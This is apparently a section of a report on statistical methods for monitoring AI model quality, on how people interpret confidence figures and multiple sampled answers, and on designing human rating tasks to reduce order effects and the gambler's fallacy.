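One widely shared claim about Claude compared scores from different sets of tasks. On April 12, 2026, the operator of a test called BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one result that the testers hadn't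 repeated.

Testing every day causes the same problem as testing 26 basketball players. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A sequential test avoids this by combining all the results into one running score. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s, and E. S. Page adapted it in 1954 for processes that might change at any time.

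Page's method can use the same multipliers as before:

1. Run the prompts many times while the model is working normally, to measure its usual success rate, here 70%.
2. Start the score at 1. Multiply it by 5/3 after each failure and by 5/7 after each success.
3. If the score falls below 1, set it back to 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 1,000.

The third step keeps a good record from hiding a later decline. Without it, 500 answers from a normal model would push the score so low that it would take about 470 answers from a weakened model to bring it back to 1.

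With 20 prompts a day, this test would detect a fall from 70% to 50% after about 70 answers, or less than four days. False alarms would be more than 10,000 answers apart on average, which is well over a year. Detecting a fall to 67% would require different multipliers and nearly 3,000 answers. Collecting those would take almost five months at 20 a day, but a company could do it in a day.

If the prompts differ in difficulty, each one should have its own multipliers. If a model normally succeeds on a prompt 95% of the time and would succeed 85% of the time after a decline, a failure on that prompt triples the odds that the model has declined. How much each failure counts depends on the model's own record, not on how easy people find the question.

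An alarm shows that results on these prompts have become worse, but not why. To find the cause, OpenAI's engineers ran the same tests on different hardware and on every recent version of Codex. No alarm doesn't mean that nothing is wrong, because a test can detect only faults that its prompts trigger. In spring 2026, a test that used Anthropic's API would have found nothing, since the problems were in Claude Code. Even a test of Claude Code would have missed the deleted reasoning unless it left a session idle for an hour and then continued it. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. That should catch faults such as misrouted requests, but the changes to Claude Code a few months later still took weeks to trace.

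## Showing people confidence figures and several answers at once

A company that keeps testing its model can tell users how reliable the answers are, for instance by marking an answer "70% likely to be right". It can also show several answers to the same question, so that users see how much the answers vary. Users have to interpret chance in both cases, and an accurate display can look wrong to them.

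### How an honest 70% can look wrong

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers marked 70% should be correct. But if 1,000 users each check ten of these answers, only about 270 will find exactly seven right, and about 150 will find at least half wrong.

Those users have some reason to doubt the figure, but not much. The probability of getting exactly five right out of ten is 10% if the true rate is 70%, and 20% if it is 60%. A user who thought both rates equally likely beforehand should now think there is about a two-in-three chance that the figure is ten points too high.

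Telling 70% from 60% reliably takes many more answers:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))/(0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 136

Here 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference if the true rate is 60%. All 136 answers must be marked 70%, so someone who checks five of them a week would need about six months.

Most people will make up their minds long before that. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence that people rely less on a system after seeing it make mistakes. An early run of misses may therefore lower trust in an accurate display, though this is an inference from how people react to errors in general.

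Suspicion can also be justified. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were attributed to the user but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. A company that just asks its model how confident it is may therefore display a figure that is too high.

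### Users' confidence and the model's

Without a confidence figure, users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

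For a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the models were more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so anyone who expected the models to perform as usual would have overestimated them.

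In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's judgments of the answers were considerably more accurate. However, no participant used a system whose wording always matched, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to one over time.

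Matched wording improved participants' judgment, but it did not make them more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They usually chose the model's answer. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

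Numerical confidence scores have the same limitation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong. A low score can still make an expert more careful. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), when the AI's confidence was low, users trusted it less, agreed with it less, and took longer to make their diagnoses.

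People can learn to correct a misleading figure if they get immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots, with a confidence figure. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could predict whether the program would count the AI as right only by learning what the figures meant. Over 50 rounds, they found out whether each prediction was correct.

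| Figures shown | Correct predictions, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Even in the reversed group, many people adapted, but 44% were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds.

The figures in this experiment were much easier to interpret than real ones. According to the formula that generated them, an answer shown at 70% was right more than 99% of the time in the standard group, but only about a quarter of the time in the group whose figures were too high. People can notice a difference that large in fifty rounds, but they would need far more rounds to notice that answers shown at 70% were right only 60% of the time.

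### Several answers at once

A company can show users several AI answers instead of a confidence figure. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages, which named either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (incorrect). People who saw passages that disagreed thought the AI was less capable. They also answered questions about the text somewhat better, after the researchers allowed for how many passages were right. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three.

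Disagreement among the passages also made people less likely to adopt the AI's answer. When two or three passages all contradicted a participant's first answer, 40 of 42 people switched to the AI's answer. When two out of three passages contradicted it, 38 of 54 did. But people were about equally reluctant to follow right and wrong majorities. Of those whose first answer was wrong, 71% switched to a correct majority, while 69% of those whose first answer was right switched to an incorrect one.

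In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person considered one question three times: with one GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers whose similarities were highlighted in color. The displays made no significant difference to trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people, the study would probably have missed an average change smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation. The effect that Lee and colleagues estimated was well below that, with disagreement lowering people's opinion of the AI by about 0.16 standard deviations.

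In the interviews, several participants took agreement between answers as a sign of reliability, and one said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." When answers disagreed, one participant concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, but another thought the variety of facts showed how much it knew. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single answer fosters undue trust, but its measurements showed no such effect.

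Showing variation had a much clearer effect on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine images. For each image, participants received a single description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), or one text that merged the nine and summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

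| Display | Claims flagged per image | False alarms | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5 of 24 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 17 of 101 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 13 of 118 | 3.93 |

The number of false alarms rose, but their share of all flagged claims fell from 21% to 11% with the combined version. Participants relied almost entirely on inconsistencies to find errors, which sometimes misled them. One person flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

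The experiment probably exaggerates the everyday benefit. Nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does, and the researchers chose difficult or ambiguous images. Lower trust was reasonable for these images, but might not be for a clear photo that the models describe well.

Long lists are also tiring to read. Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE that merges many outputs into a graph, in which each output is a path through shared words and phrases. They compared it with a plain list in three online experiments, with 47, 44 and 40 people. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied. The list was better for questions about details, such as which name appeared most often, by about 6 points when people looked at one set of outputs and 10 points when they looked at two. The best display may therefore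 depend on whether someone wants to know how much a model's answers vary or what they contain.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model can repeat the same mistake in every answer. One question in the study by Swoopes and colleagues was a riddle about three women from different families. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The task is to say which of the three has an older brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in the published example began with Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong. Swoopes and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone, since the wrong answer may be the more common one.

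Matching answers are still useful up to a point. Imagine 100 questions, of which a model always gets 60 right, gets 30 right half the time, and answers the other 10 with the same mistake every time. On the 30 uncertain questions, its wrong answers never match each other. A single answer has a 75% chance of being right. If a second answer matches it, the chance rises to 67.5/77.5, or 87%. If eight more match, the chance is 86%, because nearly all of the remaining errors are ones the model repeats every time, which more samples from the same model cannot reveal.

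People can make this mistake even when they decide for themselves. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 16 people initially gave the right country and then read two or three passages that all named the wrong one. Fifteen of them changed their answer.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but a count of matching answers is not a calibrated confidence figure. One version of the display by Chen, Iyer and Pavel described a table top as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). The 56% means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, but users could easily mistake it for the chance that the table top is marble.

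Word probabilities are just as easy to misread. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool that highlights words to which a model gave a low probability. In one example, the model chose a word with a probability of about 12%. This may only mean that the sentence had many good continuations, so the figure doesn't measure whether the statement is true.

### Percentages, dots and falling balls

Election forecasters face a similar problem. In 2016, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of winning the US presidency. Trump's victory made the forecast look wrong, although an event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten.

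In *In Dice We Trust*, Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024) studied how trust in election forecasts changes over time. According to Northwestern University's *Building Informative and Trustworthy Election Forecasts* (2024), participants each saw one of four forecast displays during ten simulated elections, in which eight forecasts were correct and two were wrong. Text and dot plots, which show possible outcomes as dots, were among the most reliable displays. People's stated trust in a display also differed from how they acted on it.

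Another approach is to show outcomes one after another. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues tested displays for the 2022 US midterm elections, including an animated board on which balls fall into place. The animation drops one ball and then 99 more, each representing one possible election result.

A designer who adapted this idea to AI answers would have to choose the balls carefully. If software randomly draws only ten outcomes, each with a 70% chance of success, 15% of viewers will see five or fewer successes, which recreates the original problem. With 100 random draws, the share of successes will usually be within nine points of 70%. A fixed display can avoid the problem by always showing exactly 70 successes in 100.

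The blog post *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) considers leaving out the percentage and showing only ranges or animated outcomes. It notes that this would no longer directly tell readers how likely each candidate is to win, which is what they want to know, and that they might find a way to work it out anyway. Chatbot users might likewise work out a percentage themselves by counting how many of the displayed answers agree.

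### Adjusting figures to fit intuition

If people misread true probabilities, a company could display altered ones that give people the right impression. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 150 people who used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 who used repayment forecasts to decide on loans. Each person saw 20 forecasts and learned the outcome after each. Some saw the original model's figures, which were off by about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans. Others saw calibrated figures, which were off by less than 1 point.

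Calibration alone made almost no difference to people's decisions, which is unsurprising because 20 forecasts are too few to reveal errors of that size. The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated figures to fit prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. People's decisions followed the adjusted forecasts more closely than the ones that were only calibrated, but their stated trust did not change.

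Nizri and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and they cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstated confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. But their own study mainly measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, not how good the decisions were. The adjustment also moves most high figures closer to 100%, and more extreme figures may simply be easier to follow. As a check, they showed one group similar figures with random outcomes, and that group's decisions followed the figures less closely. This check is inconclusive, because people who keep seeing forecasts fail have good reason to ignore them.

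The election experiments are less encouraging. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues also adjusted the displayed probabilities to account for how people perceive them, and found little or no effect on trust on average.

An adjusted figure would also look less accurate to anyone who counted the right answers. Under the formula Nizri and colleagues used for how people perceive probabilities, a display would have to show about 82% for people to treat an answer as 70% likely to be right. Someone who took the 82% literally would expect five or fewer right answers out of ten only 2% of the time, but would see this 15% of the time because the true rate is 70%. They could detect the exaggeration after about 72 answers.

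Some video games change the actual odds instead of the displayed figures. Sid Meier, the designer of *Civilization*, said in a 2010 talk that players complained about losing battles with three-to-one odds in their favor, so the developers raised the players' hidden chance of winning. In several *Fire Emblem* games, the software draws two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and an attack hits if their average is below the displayed percentage. An attack marked 70% therefore hits about 82% of the time, and one marked 30% hits about 18% of the time.

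These games adjust the displayed figure in the opposite direction from Nizri and colleagues. A display that followed *Fire Emblem* would show 70% for answers that are right 82% of the time, whereas the prospect-theory adjustment would show 82% for answers that are right 70% of the time. The games' adjustment makes misses less surprising, while the prospect-theory one makes people act more readily on a good forecast. One figure could not do both, so a company that wanted to fit users' intuition would have to decide which mattered more.

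A false figure also does more harm outside a game, where a nurse might skip checking a dose marked 82%. A company could keep the true figure and add that, of ten answers marked 70%, between five and nine will usually be right. That range covers 92% of sets of ten, and stating it warns users that several misses are normal. None of these experiments tested such a label.

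## How to sample outputs and order the rating task

A team that collects ratings can limit the damage from raters' mistaken ideas about chance by carefully choosing how many answers to sample, what order to show them in and what instructions to give. It can't stop raters from having those ideas. Most of these precautions cost little, although collecting enough ratings is expensive.

### How many answers to sample

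A rater needs only the two answers to choose between them. If the weaker model happens to write the better answer, a label in its favor is correct. But a team needs many answers from each model to find out which model is better.

Suppose that the quality of each model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that model A is better on average by d. If we draw one answer from each model, the difference in quality has an average of d and a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of the two answers add up. Averaging k answers from each model divides that standard deviation by √k. The chance that A comes out ahead is therefore

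Φ(d√k/(s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives:

| Answers from each model | Chance that A's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 67.3% |
| 50 | 84.1% |
| 100 | 92.1% |
| 135 | 95.0% |

Someone who tries each model once will prefer the worse one 44% of the time, even with perfect judgment of the answers.

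Ruling out luck takes still more. If raters always chose the better answer in a pair, A would win 55.6% of the pairs. According to Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of detecting a difference if the number of judgments is about

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. With δ = 0.056, the team needs about 830 pairs. Lee examined model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI answers. In 17.6% of them, δ was 0.10 or less, which by this formula takes at least 263 votes to detect. An inconclusive vote is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

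Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. But a win rate estimated from 50 judgments has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In Lee's example, a pilot win rate of 56% leads to a sample size of 731 judgments. The true rate could easily be 63%, which would require only about 156, or 50%, which would leave no difference to detect. It is safer to decide beforehand what difference would matter and collect enough judgments to detect it.

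The team also has to choose between more prompts and more answers per prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which a model's success rate varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. The variance of its average score over N prompts, with K answers to each, is then

(1/12 + 1/(6K))/N

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from the random draws. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the first term. With 400 ratings, one answer to each of 400 prompts gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while four answers to each of 100 prompts give 3.5. An analyst who treated those four answers as independent would wrongly report 2.5 in the second case too.

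Resampling is more useful when the team has few prompts and gives both models the same ones, since hard prompts then lower both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the sampled answers usually causes more noise in such comparisons than the choice of prompts. On a programming test with 164 problems, a difference between two models would have to be about 11 points to be significant if each model got a separate set of problems. If both got the same problems and their scores were averaged over many answers, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

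People rate answers more slowly than a computer checks programs. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of twelve AI systems, has two people rate each of 7,200 answers, which takes 576 hours at 25 judgments an hour. Sampling two answers instead of three for each question that relies entirely on human raters would save about 86 hours.

Each person usually rates many answers, and their rating habits carry over from one answer to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

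### Order, sides and timing

Crowdsourced annotation projects usually shuffle the items once and give every worker the same list. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that order effects differ between workers and tend to cancel out in the average. This takes almost no extra work, although the team has to save every order. It helps less with preference data in which only one person rates each pair, because the errors can then cancel out only across many pairs.

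Raters may also favor one side of the screen. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, using two pages of search results that differed only in background, one white and the other a glaring green. Among 1,000 untrained judges, 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In a larger test with experienced judges, being on the left raised a page's share by only about 2%, which is still enough to matter when comparing two similar models.

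If the software randomly chooses the left-right order of a pair for each of ten raters, exactly five will see each order only about 25% of the time. The team can instead randomly pick five raters to see one order and show the other five the reverse. If the software picks a new five for every pair, the order still varies unpredictably for each rater.

Scores also depend on when judges give them. Bing's judges gave scores up to 3.8 points below average (on a 100-point scale) late at night and up to 2.7 points above it during the day. If a team collects ratings of its old model at night and its new one at lunchtime, the new model may seem several points better because of the timing. In April 2021, the score of one Bing component fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, about fifteen times the usual variation, and returned to normal when Bing collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect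 that a religious festival had left some judges tired or hungry.

They recommend releasing the rating tasks for all systems at the same time and rating some items in more than one batch to reveal any drift. Mixing models within each session also prevents the distortion that arises when raters see one model's answers grouped together. The drawback is that a team has to pay for fresh ratings of the old model instead of reusing last month's.

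A session's first label can influence the ones that follow. Early in a session, judges at Bing were more likely than chance to repeat their first label, but this tendency disappeared some time after the tenth label. Differences in generosity between judges can't explain why it faded, because a generous judge gives high labels throughout. A team could therefore start each session with about ten practice items and discard their labels, which would be a tenth of the work in a session of 100 items.

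Hidden repeats, items that a rater sees twice without being told, show how consistent the ratings are. The translation sheets that Mathur and colleagues analysed had 100 items, of which 70 were ordinary translations. The other 30 were included to check the raters: ten repeats, ten deliberately damaged translations and ten translations by a human expert.

Ten repeats are too few to judge one rater's consistency. A rater who gives the same label 68% of the time has about a 19% chance of doing so on five or fewer of ten repeats. Repeats are more useful for finding the kinds of items that people rate inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to test its models because slight ones were so inconsistent. If the sequence of items before the two showings differs, repeats can also help measure order effects, but only in large numbers, because people are inconsistent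 for many other reasons.

### Why balanced batches can backfire

Putting exactly five good and five bad answers in every batch of ten, to avoid long runs of either, makes the gambler's fallacy correct, because each batch becomes a real version of Rabin's imaginary urn. If the first three answers are good, the next one is less likely to be good, since only two of the remaining seven are.

Raters who work through many such batches can learn the pattern. A rater who keeps count and always guesses the kind with more answers left will get an average of

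m + (4ᵐ/C(2m, m) − 1)/2

guesses right in a batch of 2m answers, half of them good, where C(2m, m) is the number of possible orders. For a batch of ten, that is 6.5 correct guesses without reading anything, compared with 5 for someone who guesses blindly. By the last answer, the rater knows what is coming. The loan officers' sessions had the same flaw.

The quota also makes the results hard to interpret. If raters switch labels too often, an analyst can't tell whether they believe that chance evens out or have noticed that the quota makes this batch even out. And a rater who misjudges one answer may mislabel another to make the count fit the quota.

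Longer batches weaken the pattern. With 50 good and 50 bad answers in random order, a rater who keeps count of each kind would guess 56 out of 100 correctly. Drawing each answer independently is better still, though some batches will then contain eight good ones. If a study needs equal numbers, the team can balance them across the whole project, where no rater can see the quota.

### What to tell raters

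The instructions could state how often answers are good, but this may encourage raters to expect reversals, as people did with a bingo cage of 50 red and 50 blue balls in Rao and Hastie's experiments. People made this error even though they had all first answered comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers had taken special care to check that they understood that each ball went back into the cage.

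If the instructions omit the rate, raters will estimate it from the answers they see and may expect a run to continue. This expectation is partly reasonable, and mixing answers from several unnamed models makes a run less informative about the next answer. So it seems better to leave the rate out unless raters need it. The instructions can still explain that the software draws each answer separately, that runs are normal and that there is no quota, if all of this is true.

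No experiment appears to have tested such a warning on people who rate AI outputs. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, a review, notes that correcting gamblers' misperceptions may have limited effect. Training people to avoid other errors of judgment has improved their decisions for up to three months, but raters may not apply what they learn without a reminder.

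Showing people real random sequences is more promising. In the experiment by Farmer and colleagues, people who watched 200 random outcomes in long stretches later produced more realistic sequences themselves. A team could show raters a few hundred coin flips before they begin. This would take only minutes, but nobody knows whether it would change their ratings.

Another option is to make each item seem unrelated to the last. According to *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies*, earlier studies found that people expect fewer reversals when they see events as unrelated. Mixing topics might be an easy way to do this, and Thomas and colleagues recommend it for a different reason, to keep judges from comparing each document with the last.

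Teams should also consider when to tell raters about their mistakes. Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017), in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, report that a run of identical outcomes led people to bet on a reversal only if they had also been guessing wrong. If so, it may be better to give feedback at the end of a batch than after every item, although raters who misunderstood the task would then go uncorrected for longer. But people don't need to know they guessed wrong to expect a reversal, because Rao and Hastie's participants did so without ever learning whether their predictions were right.

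A simpler measure is to let raters call a tie, so that they don't have to choose based on a vague feeling that one side is due to win. Lee found that ties are concentrated among closely matched models, where such feelings are most likely to affect the choice. But a tie doesn't help show which model is better, so the team has to collect more ratings.

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists twelve questions for a team to ask before it collects data. Draws, Rieger and colleagues adapted the questions from a 2011 list for business decisions by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony. They include whether workers can see other people's ratings and whether workers know at the start how long the task will take. For each likely bias, the team can measure its effect, change the task or describe the problem when it publishes the data.

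None of the twelve questions covers the gambler's fallacy. The closest concerns anchoring, where people focus too much on a reference point. In Draws and colleagues' example, a worker picking out paella pans is more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan after a series of products that aren't kitchenware than among real paella pans. In this report's terms, that is a contrast effect. A team that uses the list should add a thirteenth question about whether raters might think that a particular label is due or that a model is on a streak.

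### When random samples look wrong

When a task shows raters several randomly sampled outputs from one model together, some may be nearly identical. Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of invented historical figures, and most of the characters were called Elara. A rater who sees the name three times in four biographies may suspect a software fault, although the name repeats because the model gives it a high probability.

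Makers of music players have faced similar complaints for two decades. In 2005, the journalist Steven Levy wrote that his iPod seemed to play favorites. When he used Apple's Autofill to load a smaller iPod with about 120 random songs from his library of more than 3,000, it picked three songs from the same album more than once. In *Does Your iPod Really Play Favorites?*, Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane (2009) calculated how often this should happen with 250 albums of twelve songs each. The chance that a particular album supplies three or more songs is about 1%, but the chance that at least one album does is 94%. Their tests on real iPods found no evidence that the shuffle wasn't random.

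That September, Apple (2005) announced Smart Shuffle, which let users change the "randomness" of shuffled songs. Instructions quoted by a reader of MacDailyNews (2005) describe a slider that made several songs in a row by the same artist more or less likely, with "random" in the middle.

Spotify went further and changed the order for everyone. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) explains that the service had used a method that makes every order equally likely, but users complained that it wasn't random. Its engineers replaced it with one that spreads out each artist's songs. If a playlist has four songs by one band, they now appear about 20% to 30% of the playlist's length apart, so a listener who has just heard the band is right to expect a different artist next.

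The engineers blamed the gambler's fallacy, but they also noted that some people didn't want to hear the same artist two or three times within a short period. Listeners can have that preference even if they understand chance perfectly.

By 2025, Spotify had been using purely random orders again for five years, and listeners were still complaining. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) describes the new solution, which generates several random orders, deducts points from each for recently played songs that come early, and plays the order with the highest score. This is now the default for paying users, who can switch back to purely random orders.

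Choosing among random orders changes the odds, although Spotify says it hasn't changed the mathematics of randomness. Suppose the software generates three orders and only one song has been played recently. That song has a 20% chance of landing in the first fifth of any one order. It lands in the first fifth of the chosen order only if it does so in all three, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%.

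Removing repeats does no harm in a playlist, but it can badly distort the results of a rating task. Suppose a model is sampled ten times and gives the same correct answer seven times and three different wrong answers. If the software shows each distinct answer once, the rater sees one right answer out of four, and the model's success rate appears to be 25% instead of 70%. If the model had instead given seven different correct answers and made the same mistake three times, the rate would appear to be 88%. The team would also miss how often the model repeats itself, which may be its main weakness in creative writing.

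The team can avoid showing repeats without losing this information by having raters judge each distinct answer once and then counting each label as many times as its answer occurred. In the first example, this gives the correct 70% and saves six ratings. This method works well for short answers, but with long ones someone has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

Choosing outputs that differ widely makes more sense when training a reward model. The reward model learns almost nothing from comparing two nearly identical answers, and a label comparing two different answers is correct however the team chose them. But the reward model will then learn more about unusual answers than about those the sampled model writes most often, so the team should record how it chose the pairs.

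### An experiment on order alone

An experiment can measure how order affects preference labels by giving all raters the same pairs in different orders. A version with 240 raters could work as follows.

1. Other raters first judge a large pool of pairs. The team picks 20 close pairs, on which opinion is about evenly split, and 40 clear pairs, on which at least 90% agree.
2. The team fixes the sides. In 20 of the clear pairs the better answer is on the left, and in the other 20 it is on the right. Half of the raters get a mirror image of the whole set, so that no answer is always on the same side.
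3. The software shuffles the 60 pairs separately for each rater and divides them into two sittings of 30. Within each half of the raters, only the order differs.
4. Raters must choose one answer in each pair. They get no feedback and no information about the models.
5. For every choice, the software records the rater, the time, the pair, its position, the side chosen and the previous label.
6. The analyst compares how often raters chose the left answer in a close pair that came right after a clear pair. One group of choices followed a clear pair with the better answer on the left, and the other followed one with the better answer on the right.

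The comparison in step 6 uses the type of the previous pair rather than the previous label because the shuffle randomizes only the type. A rater who always leans toward the left option will often choose left twice in a row, which looks like assimilation even if one choice doesn't affect the next.

Estimating the size of the effect still requires the previous label. Suppose raters choose left in 90% of clear pairs when the better answer is on the left and in 10% when it is on the right. In the close pairs that come next, they choose left 46% of the time after the better answer was on the left and 54% of the time after it was on the right. That is a difference of −8 percentage points, but the rate of choosing left in the clear pairs differed by only 80 points, not 100. The estimated effect of having just chosen left is therefore −8/0.8, or −10 points. This assumes that a clear pair affects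 the next choice only through the side the rater chose.

Each group would contain about 1,570 choices, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference if the choices are roughly independent. The whole experiment takes 14,400 judgments, or 576 hours at the rate the *Qistas* plan assumes, so short answers would be sensible. The experiment is less suited to studying runs, because only about 500 close pairs would follow two clear pairs in a row with the better answer on the left, and about 500 would follow two with the better answer on the right. With groups of that size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.
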